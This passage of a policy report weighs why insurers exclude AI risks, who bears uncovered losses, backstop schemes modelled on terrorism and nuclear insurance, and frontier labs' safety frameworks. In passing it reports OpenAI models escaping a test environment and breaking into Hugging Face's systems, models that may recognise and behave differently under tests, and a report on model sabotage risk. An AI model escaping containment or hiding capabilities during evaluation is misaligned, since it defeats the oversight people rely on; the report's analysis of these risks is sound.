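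### Whether ambiguity explains the exclusions

It is easier to explain why insurers drop AI cover than why they then refuse to sell it. CSIS quotes the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, which found in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". If an insurer knew that a customer had a 3% chance each year of a $1 million AI claim, silent cover would cost it an average of $30,000 a year, for which it charged nothing. If the customer would stay and pay the same premium, the insurer would be better off dropping the cover at any probability above zero, so even Bewley's cautious decision-maker would drop it. Ambiguity is needed only to explain why the insurer doesn't then offer the cover at a price.

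Few insurers sell cover to replace what their AI exclusions remove. Rosanes reports that no insurer operating under state-approved forms does, whereas separate cyber policies already existed when the Insurance Services Office (ISO) excluded cyber losses. Some evidence suggests that insurers exclude AI partly because they don't know the probability of losses. Lloyd's market participants said in a 2025 survey that their views on AI rested mostly on opinion because they had little data. The size of losses is as unclear as their frequency. An Air Canada chatbot's false promise cost the airline C$812, while Anthropic's copyright settlement came to $1.5 billion.

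Adverse selection is a better explanation for the thin market for specialist AI cover than for the exclusions. A standard policy that covers AI without mentioning it insures careful and careless users alike. Once the insurer excludes AI and sells that cover separately, the customers who ask for it are more likely to be the riskier ones. Insurers could reduce the problem by checking how each customer uses AI. Andrews found in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* that a few had started to ask, but that this was not yet a standard part of deciding whom to cover.

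Correlated losses give insurers a reason to refuse coverage even when they know the odds. Losses can also accumulate within one policy. Lyons describes a faulty AI inspection system that passes a whole production run of defective goods, which leads to thousands of identical claims instead of one bad unit. But an insurer worried only about accumulated losses could cap them and still cover isolated errors, whereas CG 40 47 also excludes the builder's single bad estimate.

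Lawsuits are a simpler motive. Wolfe Research estimates that people filed about 800 consumer lawsuits over AI against US businesses in 2025, up 140% in a year. Lawsuits also best explain why Berkley excludes "alleged" use, because a US liability insurer's duty to pay for a customer's legal defence generally depends on what the plaintiff alleges. But few of the lawsuits seem to have reached insurers so far, so an insurer that acts on the trend is relying on a forecast. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" in October 2026.

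An insurer may also want to keep its options open. A filing costs little, and an approved exclusion lets the insurer react quickly if claims rise. This motive best fits AIG's statement that it had no current plans to use its exclusion, and McMullin's view that insurers are still weighing their choices. Ambiguity makes the option more valuable, but an insurer can want it without disliking ambiguity.

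The following evidence would help to separate these motives:

| Motive | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Insurers offer the cover back at prices near the worst estimate, and lower them as loss records improve |
| Adverse selection | Insurers restore cover for customers whose use of AI they can check |
| Correlated loss | Insurers restore cover for isolated errors but keep excluding failures of shared models, even with good records |
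| Lawsuits | Exclusions follow the kinds of claim that plaintiffs bring most often, and ease where courts are less generous |
| Keeping an option | Few renewed policies contain the exclusion until claims rise |

Comparing Britain with the United States is the closest thing so far to a test of whether ambiguity alone explains the exclusions. Insurers in both countries face the same models and have the same short record of losses, so ambiguity alone should have led them to similar policies. Their policies differ, as do their courts and regulators, which suggests that American litigation matters a good deal. However, the British evidence covers only some insurers, and explicit cover can come with low limits. A fairer test would repeat Hogarth and Kunreuther's experiment with AI policies, giving underwriters the same average loss while varying whether experts agree, whether customers share a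 model and whether the insurer can inspect them.

For now, insurers' wish to keep an option open best explains the filings, and correlated loss best explains the low limits on the cover that remains. Ambiguity probably contributes to both, but there is little sign yet of insurers selling cover at high prices, which would identify its effect.

### Who carries the loss

Contracts usually prevent a business without AI cover from recovering its losses from the company that supplied the model. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Anthropic and others have similar terms. Suppose a company pays $20,000 a year for a model whose error leads to a $1 million injury claim. If the company's insurance policy contains CG 40 47, the insurer may pay nothing, the supplier owes at most $20,000, and the company must pay the other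 $980,000. If the company goes bankrupt, the injured person bears any loss it cannot pay.

The main exception is intellectual property. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google protect business customers against infringement claims, but this protection does not cover bodily injury, discrimination, defamation or fraud. Many companies may not realise how exposed they are. In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, Erin Kenneally, whose firm sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters, says that most companies have not bought AI policies. According to the article, many have lost AI cover anyway.

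People with no contract can be worse off. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face had no agreement with OpenAI to rely on. It asked for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper. An ordinary cyber policy's coverage of such a break-in may depend on how the policy defines "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover the actions of a runaway AI agent.

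Frontier developers are short of cover too. The insurance broker Aon arranged $300 million of cover for OpenAI, while large companies can buy billions in established lines such as property insurance. Aon's Kevin Kalinich says the insurance industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for the companies that build the models, meaning investors have not committed enough capital to this kind of risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and funds to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. A captive can bring tax advantages and pass part of the risk on to reinsurers, but the developer's own money covers the rest. CSIS calls it "a balance sheet partition". A captive could not cover a disaster large enough to ruin the developer, beyond whatever the reinsurers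 had agreed to pay. Anthropic has also reportedly considered using investors' money for future settlements, which would in effect make its shareholders its insurers.

Self-insurance is worse for a developer's possible victims than for the developer. With a fixed sum of insurance, victims know that some money is available. What a self-insured developer can pay depends on how much the company is worth after the accident, and a serious enough accident would reduce that sharply. Governments have dealt with the same problem in nuclear power by adding other sources of money.

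### Whether the exclusions have slowed AI adoption

CSIS warns that if insurers exclude AI at the next round of renewals, American businesses will undoubtedly adopt it more slowly, and that in the worst case the AI revolution could halt. As a precedent, it cites the 2012 decision by the United States and Europe to cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Exports plummeted because nearly all major ports refuse ships without liability cover.

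AI has no equivalent of the port, because a company can generally use a chatbot without showing anybody an insurance policy. Business customers often do require proof of insurance from their suppliers, as CSIS says, but a supplier can still show them a general liability policy that excludes AI. The exclusions could slow adoption only if companies know about them and care, and Kenneally's account suggests that many don't know.

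The available figures show no slowdown. Rosanes cites a 2026 survey by the software company ServiceTitan of more than 1,000 leaders in commercial contracting, in which 38% reported a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17% a year earlier. Contractors are a useful group to watch because 3,955 of the 4,078 filing records concern types of insurance that they and other small businesses commonly buy. However, the survey measures AI's effects, not how many firms use it, and most respondents probably answered before any exclusion reached their policies. It also can't show what would have happened without the exclusions.

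CSIS's warning is therefore a forecast that nobody has yet been able to check. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the research, also developed one of the paper's main recommendations, a system of licensed bodies to verify AI. That is a reason to scrutinize the forecast, but not to dismiss it. Two leading scholars of insurance law, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, predicted in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable would prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market will develop, as one did for cyber losses.

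AI exclusions take effect at different times in different states because each state approves them separately, and they apply to a policy only once it renews. Researchers could compare similar firms that renewed before and after their insurer adopted an exclusion, to see whether the second group cut back on AI, bought specialist cover or carried on as before. They would need to know which policies contain the exclusion, and state filings do not include that information.

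## Pooled cover and government backstops

Insurers that have refused to cover a risk may start covering it if somebody with more money agrees to pay the largest losses. Insurers can form a pool, so that each pays a small share of the losses from any disaster. A government can also provide a backstop, a promise to pay losses above a certain amount.

A government backstop can work even when nobody knows the odds any better than before. The insurer whose 1,000 customers all use one AI model had to charge $111,000 for $1 million of cover, because there was a 1% yearly chance of a fault that triggers every claim. Of that price, $99,000 paid for capital. If the government pays all claims above the first $100 million for free, the insurer needs only $100 million, and its price falls to $12,900, the same as if failures were independent. Taxpayers take on an expected bill of $9 million a year, or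 $9,000 a policy. If the government charged the insurer that amount, the policy would cost $21,900, about a fifth of the original price. Most of the saving therefore comes from the government's ability to borrow after a disaster, which means the insurer doesn't have to keep the money ready.

The backstop moves the ambiguity to the government without reducing it. If the chance of the fault could be anywhere from 0.5% to 3%, a fair charge could be from $4,500 to $27,000 per policy, and officials have to pick a figure.

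### Terrorism insurance after September 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary business policies without charging extra, much as they later covered AI. The attacks that month cost them about $60 billion in today's money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Reinsurers paid about two thirds of the insured losses, as the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) notes, and then they and the insurers began to exclude terrorism. Where cover survived, it could be extremely expensive. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, according to Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*

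There is good evidence that terrorism cover disappeared, but much weaker evidence of how much damage this did. Lenders often require insurance before they finance a building, so many people feared for the property market. When President George W. Bush signed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002, he said that the lack of cover had stopped or delayed more than $15 billion of property deals. The figure came from a survey by the Real Estate Roundtable, a trade group that wanted the law, and it doesn't show how many of those deals a weak property market would have stopped anyway. In the Act itself, Congress wrote only that missing cover "could seriously hamper" construction and property purchases. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks, including lost output, at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars and blame most of it on public fear. They think the insurers' retreat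 made matters worse but don't estimate by how much.

The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover on much the same terms as the rest of a commercial policy, but it doesn't set the price or require customers to buy the cover. The government charges insurers nothing in advance. It shares their losses if the Treasury Secretary certifies an attack as terrorism and the industry's losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant types of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion of such premiums and $1.2 billion of claims would pay the first $200 million and 20% of the remaining $1 billion, or $400 million in total. The government would pay the other $800 million. The scheme covers no more than $100 billion of losses a year.

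The government later recovers money through a surcharge on premiums across the industry. The law sets a target for what the industry should bear, which for 2025 was $53.3 billion or the whole insured loss, whichever was smaller. The compulsory surcharge must raise 140% of the gap between that target and what insurers have already paid. If an attack cost $30 billion and the government paid $12 billion of it, the surcharge would raise $16.8 billion, more than the government had spent. If an attack cost $90 billion and the government paid $50 billion, the surcharge would raise only about $18.6 billion. Taxpayers would bear most of the remainder unless the Treasury chose to collect more, so the subsidy is largest for the worst attacks.

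Terrorism cover became available again. About 60% to 80% of commercial customers now have it, depending on the measure, and roughly a third of the cover carries no separate charge. Terrorism premiums have made up 1% to 2% of all premiums in the relevant types of insurance since 2003. The U.S. Department of the Treasury reports that uptake has recently declined somewhat, but it cannot tell why from its data.

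Nobody can say whether that price is right. Insurers other than captives collected about $64 billion for terrorism cover between 2003 and 2025. The Treasury has never certified an attack, so the government has paid nothing. Congress meant the programme to last three years, while insurers gathered data and built up capital. Insurers did build up capital, but the Congressional Research Service finds little sign of a lasting private solution. Congress has extended the programme four times, and in 2026 the House and Senate each passed a bill to extend it by seven more years. The two bills still differed on key thresholds in late September (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Rare disasters produce very little data, so a backstop can't easily give insurers time to collect enough.

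The Act would not cover most AI accidents, because the Treasury can certify only attacks meant to coerce the public or the government. A fault that spread through thousands of companies by accident would not qualify. Cyber insurers have a similar problem. In a public comment to the Treasury, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued that the terrorism programme was never designed for cyber losses and that Congress should create a separate reinsurance scheme for them (FDD, 2026).

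### Nuclear liability, layer by layer

Anybody trying to make companies safer will find more to copy in nuclear power. In the 1950s electric utilities were unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers were unwilling to provide it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made the operator of a plant responsible for compensating the public, required it to carry insurance, and put government money behind that. Trout and colleagues give the approximate size of the layers today:

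| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | About $500 million |
| Second | All reactor operators together, after the accident | About $13 billion |
| Third | The government | No fixed sum |

The Act limits the industry's liability to the first two layers. The third layer is less definite, because the Act leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims for damage beyond the first two.

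For the first layer, insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on this cover. Its nuclear engineers inspect each plant, and a poor inspection raises the plant's premium. According to Trout, its ratings broadly agree with the safety regulator's reports. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that insurers were assuming one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor, while the government's own study had estimated one in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents and near misses found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. Part of the gap between the estimates may come from the margins that insurers add for ambiguity, so their caution may partly explain why their figure was closer. Insurers have not grown much more willing to take the risk, as the pool's maximum cover is little higher after inflation than it was in 1957.

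Operators pay for the second layer through retrospective premiums, which they owe only if an accident at any plant exhausts the first layer. Every operator then owes a share, about $140 million per reactor if some 95 reactors split $13 billion. A utility in Arizona therefore has money at stake in the maintenance of a plant in Ohio, which gives it a reason to want inspections there and to accept them at its own plants in return.

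Utilities do much of this monitoring of one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and spreads good practice. Utilities must belong to the institute to join Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which the institute took warnings that a utility had ignored to the utility's board and the regulator, and the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

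The shared bill cannot be the whole explanation. Congress introduced retrospective premiums in 1975, but the industry founded the institute only in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Operators learned from the accident that one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. Trout also credits peer pressure and the constant threat of tougher regulation. The shared bill probably helped sustain the monitoring, but fear for the industry's survival seems to have started it.

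### Proposals for AI

Before joining AIUC, Trout wrote two short papers in 2024 on different parts of the problem. The paper on the nuclear precedent deals with catastrophes that insurers could still cover. Trout proposes making the developers of the most advanced models liable for these, up to a cap, whether or not they were at fault. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable, and the developers would have to carry insurance. Trout expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the danger, and premiums would make them pay now for a distant, uncertain cost.

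*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government promise to pay for AI catastrophes that insurers could not cover, in exchange for a fee from developers on every large training run. Officials would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was. Because developers have a reason to give low estimates, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks respondents for their own answer and a prediction of what others will say, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

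The fees would help pay for safety research, with public money added according to how many developers supported a project. Under the usual matching formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. A project given $1 million by each of ten developers would receive $100 million in total, while a project given $10 million by one developer would receive no public money.

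Trout's 2025 paper examines compulsory insurance more closely, starting with how insurers have coped with past catastrophes. They did fairly well with dangers they knew about but could not measure, and badly with those they had never considered. Life insurers, who plan for epidemics, came through the Covid-19 pandemic without much trouble, but business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. A law that names the catastrophes to be covered would at least force insurers to think about them.

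Trout warns against a mandate that applies to many companies, requires only about $100 million of cover, and lets insurers exclude catastrophes. Insurers would compete for the business and learn what to charge only as claims came in, while the largest developers would use their own captive insurers. Trout prefers a mandate that applies to a few frontier developers, requires at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and bans captives. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit, and that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. Trout therefore proposes that the government encourage developers to form their own mutual, and threaten to make insurers form a pool if the developers do not.

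In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout and colleagues propose more layers of cover. Ordinary insurers and a developers' mutual would pay first, with some help from catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds are expensive and supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, so they could pay for only a small share of losses. The government would pay for losses beyond what these layers cover. It could also share summary results that no private insurer could produce, from its classified tests of whether models help people build weapons.

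CSIS proposes similar layers but would add the federal one last. It calls first for a national database of AI incidents and a map of the losses companies cannot insure. Congress would then define exactly which events the backstop covered, how large the losses had to be, and who certified them. The drug company Merck's dispute with its insurers over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack is a warning about unclear terms. They disagreed about whether a policy's war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses, and did not settle until January 2024.

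| Proposal | Who pays first | What the state asks in return | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout 2024, capped liability | The developer's compulsory insurer | Insurance, and liability without proof of fault | Losses above the cap |
| Trout 2024, government indemnity | The government | A fee for each large training run | Extinction |
| Trout 2025, mandate | A developers' mutual or a forced pool | Cover for named catastrophes, without captives | Losses above the limit, and harms with no clear culprit |
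| Trout and colleagues | Private insurers and a developers' mutual | Security rules, disclosure and perhaps premiums | A general economic slump |
| CSIS | Private cover, then an industry pool | Industry money below the federal layer | Events outside the legal definition |

### Whether a backstop subsidises danger

Like any insurance, a backstop creates moral hazard. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a plain subsidy and cite evidence that it has made people less careful. But refusing to legislate wouldn't remove the problem because, as they point out, governments cannot credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help or to let a vital industry collapse. Developers therefore already have a free, unwritten backstop, and a written one would at least allow the government to demand something in return.

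CSIS makes a weaker argument that if insurers turn out not to need the backstop, it will never trigger and will cost nothing. But a backstop can change insurers' behaviour even if it never pays out. The terrorism programme has never paid a claim, yet insurers have relied on it for more than twenty years when deciding what to sell and how much to charge.

A government can charge companies for its backstop, but the charge has to depend on how careful each company is. For years, the nuclear scheme set a plant's fee for government cover by multiplying its maximum power output by a fixed rate. Trout observes that this gave operators no reason to run a plant more safely once it was built. The fee Trout proposes depends partly on how much computing power a training run uses, and would have the same weakness unless officials also adjusted it for each developer's precautions.

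If they did, it could work well. Suppose the developer in the running example keeps all the benefits of releasing its system, feels sure the system is safe, and must pay a fee equal to the official probability of danger multiplied by the possible loss. Releasing now would bring in $100 billion minus a fee based on a $1,000 billion loss, and staged release would bring in $70 billion minus a fee based on a $200 billion loss. The developer would choose staged release once the official probability rose above 3.75%, whatever its own estimate.

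The fee would then depend mainly on the official probability. The Bayesian Truth Serum rewards experts for answering honestly, but they can still disagree. A fee based on the 75th percentile of AI experts' extinction estimates in the 2022 tournament would be 48 times one based on the 25th percentile. The choice of whom to survey would therefore affect the fee more than the developer's conduct.

The academics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that private insurers could tell careful AI developers from careless ones either. Trout replies that insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks certain protections, as cyber insurers do with companies that rely on passwords alone. Trout also argues that even a crude price based on the size of a developer's operations would discourage it from expanding too fast. The argument about size is convincing, but the one about protections is less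 convincing for the worst dangers, because extra login checks are known to stop intruders and nobody yet has an equally proven way to keep a very capable system under control.

CSIS's staged approach would address the pricing problem by collecting data first. Incident reports should help insurers price routine errors, such as a system entering the wrong medical code. They will be much less useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, which the federal layer is meant to cover. Trout and colleagues think that waiting for losses to reveal the danger would repeat the mistake insurers made before 2001.

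A developers' mutual would have few members to share its losses. The nuclear industry spreads its bill over some 95 reactors, while only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. If five of them shared a $13 billion layer, each would owe $2.6 billion, possibly just after the disaster had wrecked the value of all five. Inspection would also be a problem. Nuclear utilities had regional monopolies when they began inspecting one another, so they lost little by opening their plants to each other. AI developers are rivals with secrets to protect, so close inspection of one another's models seems much harder to arrange, though they could still agree on common standards and pay for research together.

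### Whether a cap weakens care

Trout argues that a cap on liability need not reward carelessness, because bankruptcy already limits what any company can pay, and a cap well above a developer's wealth, together with compulsory insurance, would expose it to more of the loss than it faces now. Beyond some point, which Trout suggests is around $200 billion, a higher cap would not make anybody more careful and would only lead developers to do less.

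This holds for precautions that make a disaster less likely, but not for those that make it smaller. In the running example, the safeguards cut the damage from a dangerous system from $1,000 billion to $200 billion. With a cap of $200 billion, the developer owes the same amount either way, so liability gives it no reason to spend $30 billion on the safeguards. A fee charged in advance on the full expected loss would give it a reason, as would a regulation requiring the safeguards. Trout doesn't present insurance as a substitute for regulation, and worries in the 2025 paper that it might crowd regulation out. But Trout replies that the two can support each other, since car insurers helped make airbags compulsory.

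### Losses that nobody can pay

No fund, company or government could compensate anyone for human extinction, as Trout accepts. For extinction, the indemnity is in effect a tax on danger, useful only for changing what developers do beforehand.

A tax on the extinction risk of an AI training run could be set at the probability of extinction multiplied by the loss. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A developer would owe $80 billion for a run with a one-in-a-million chance of causing those deaths and $80 trillion for a run with a one-in-a-thousand chance. Few developers could pay the first amount and none could pay the second, so the tax would work as a ban on any run that officials could not place well below one in a million. Surveys of experts cannot measure a probability that small. A government would have to decide how much evidence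 of safety to demand before it could set the tax, and it would face the same decision without a tax.

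## Safeguards triggered when a danger cannot be ruled out

Frontier developers use rule-out thresholds to decide when their models need particular safeguards. They name a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and list the safeguards that a model with that capability would need. Then they test each new model. If the tests can no longer rule out the capability, the developer applies the safeguards without waiting for proof that the model has it.

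A rule-out threshold requires the developer to show that a model lacks the named capability, so the safeguards apply if the tests are inconclusive or were never run. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which people who want to restrict a product have to show that it does harm, and an inconclusive study leaves it unrestricted.

### What it takes to rule out a danger

In the running example, the safeguards are worth their cost once the probability of danger exceeds about 3.6%, so a developer could treat the danger as ruled out when the top of its probability range falls below that figure. Suppose every safe system passes the developer's test, but some dangerous systems pass too. If the range starts at 1% to 20%, a pass brings the top below 3.6% only if the test catches at least 85% of dangerous systems. If the range starts at 1% to 40%, the test has to catch about 94%. A test that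 catches only half leaves the top of the narrower range at about 11%, so the developer would have to add the safeguards even though the system passed.

| Rule | Range 1% to 20% | Range 1% to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Refuse | Refuse |
| Maxmin expected utility | Staged release | Refuse |
| Rule-out threshold | Staged release | Staged release |

The rule-out threshold is milder than maximin because doubt leads to a safeguard rather than a ban. If the system turns out to be safe, the safeguard will have cost $30 billion, whereas a ban would have cost $100 billion.

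But the rule assumes that the safeguards are good enough. At the highest probability in the wide range, staged release is worth −$38 billion, yet a developer following the rule would choose it anyway, because the rule depends only on whether the model might be dangerous. A developer needs another rule for when its safeguards fall short. Anthropic's original rule for such cases was to stop.

### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

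Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of its kind, in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the baseline and ASL-3 as a stricter set for more dangerous models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks below acceptable levels.

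Anthropic's original policy relied on tests chosen in advance, with a buffer so that a model would trigger them well before it became dangerous. The company dropped both in October 2024 because it thought that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too strict, and that nobody yet knew how to set the size of the buffer. From then on, its staff had to make the case that a model was far enough below each threshold. If they could not, the stricter safeguards applied.

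In February 2025 Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections, but warned that a model in the near future might. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, although it had "not yet determined" whether the model's capabilities required them. It had ruled out a need for anything stricter, and said it might relax the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

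The safeguards were narrow. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor a conversation in real time, block a small class of content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They target extended help with making a weapon rather than single facts that anybody can look up. They moderately increase the computing needed and sometimes block legitimate questions. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are very large files, this limit would make them slow to steal and give the company a better chance of noticing.

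Most users would hardly notice safeguards like these, which makes it easier to justify applying them when a danger cannot be ruled out. Removing them has proved harder than applying them. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect fourteen months after Opus 4 was released, commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections.

A safeguard may not work even when it is switched on. According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers had a gap it did not notice for eleven months. It revised its past assessment of the weapons risk as a result. A rule-out threshold puts the burden of proof on claims that a model is harmless. Applying the same standard to safeguards would mean presuming they have gaps until someone shows otherwise.

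### Tests that support neither conclusion

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that it could show to governments and other companies. In a February 2026 post explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that this had mostly not happened. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company called this the "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended.

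A trial published the same month shows how this happens. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use mid-2025 AI models, while the other 76 had the internet. Between June and August 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance.

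Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core set of tasks, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was largest in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

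A regulator who needed proof of danger would find none in this trial and would leave the models alone. But a developer that keeps safeguards until danger is ruled out could not use the trial to drop them, because the results are consistent with AI help more than doubling a novice's chances of completing a typical task. Ruling out a doubling of the completion rate for the core tasks would have taken roughly three times as many participants, because so few people finished them. Even that larger trial would have tested models from mid-2025, and Anthropic was already publishing risk assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 by the time the results appeared.

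Larger trials would narrow the range but take longer to run, so developers have to rely on quick tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that the company's models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. A model that behaves differently when tested could appear in these tests to lack a capability that it has.

The same ambiguity affected a different threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. So it took a less drastic step than applying the next level of safeguards: it wrote a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, and promised one for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic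 Risk Report*, staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

Applying safeguards before a danger is confirmed has another drawback, which Anthropic acknowledged in its February post. The developer protects its own users sooner, but its uncertainty gives others less reason to be alarmed, so it has only a weak case when it asks competitors or a government to do the same.

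### How much doubt is enough at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first version. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the release of any model that reaches "High" capability. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and recommends whether to treat a model as High. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

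The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set a warning line below each dangerous level of capability. When a model's test scores cross the line, the company assesses how close the model is to the dangerous level and plans a response. In August 2025, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed the warning line for help with weapons of mass destruction. The company added safeguards while it continued to study whether the model had reached the dangerous level.

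All three companies therefore put weapons safeguards on a model within about three months of one another, though none had concluded that its model was dangerous. They differed in what they counted as sufficient doubt. Anthropic lacked a convincing argument for safety, OpenAI judged that the evidence was close enough, and Google DeepMind relied on a test score. Google DeepMind's warning line is like the buffer that Anthropic gave up. A company can argue its way around a judgement more easily than around a score, but a score is useful only while the tests can still distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. By August 2026, Anthropic's models did too well on its best tests of research tasks for those tests to make that distinction.

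### Why Anthropic dropped its absolute limit

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models, regardless of what other companies did. Version 3 removed this requirement, which had limited the absolute risk from Anthropic's own models. The policy now lists measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, along with stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires the company to publish a safety roadmap and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Anthropic treats the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress towards them.

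Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a collective-action problem as the main reason. The danger to society depends on all frontier developers together. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's February post adds a practical reason, which is that the strictest security standard in a report by the research organisation RAND, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

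To test the first argument on the running example, suppose a rival will release a similar system without safeguards, and three quarters of any damage will happen whatever the developer does. The developer then attributes only a quarter of each loss to itself, which is $250 billion for immediate release and $50 billion for staged release. At a 40% chance of danger, staged release is now worth $22 billion, compared with −$38 billion before. A developer following maxmin expected utility would no longer refuse to release the system, but it would still add the safeguards, because immediate release is worth −$40 billion. Anthropic did something similar when it kept its safeguards and gave up the duty to stop.

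The calculation assumes, though, that the rival would cause most of the damage but supply none of the benefits. If the rival's system also supplied three quarters of the benefits, every figure in the table would shrink by the same proportion, and the developer would still refuse. The collective-action argument therefore depends on the careful company offering something its rivals would not. Anthropic thinks it does, through its safety research and its influence on other companies. That may be right, but any developer can make the same claim, and a company is not a neutral judge of how much its absence would matter.

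Critics reply that Anthropic abandoned its commitment once keeping it looked expensive. PC Gamer reported the change as the end of the company's defining safety promise. The timing partly supports this reading. Anthropic described the cost of the ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable, and it rewrote the policy before it had to meet any of the costlier levels. It also conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones go ahead, had not yet arisen. If a company keeps a limit only while doing so costs little, outsiders have little evidence of what it will do when the danger is greatest.

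A company that promises safeguards that do not exist can keep its promise only by stopping indefinitely. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but that would have been worse. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, takes a middle position in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It would rather have a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow in practice. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and it notes that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. The worry seems reasonable, because competitors that copied the first version of the policy could copy the weaker one too.

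Anthropic has since clarified that version 3 does not rule out pausing. The company says it can pause whenever it thinks fit and would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer, but the decision remains its own.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Anthropic kept part of the old limit as promises that apply only in certain competitive situations. These promises cover "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

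| What Anthropic would need to establish | What it would then do |
|---|---|
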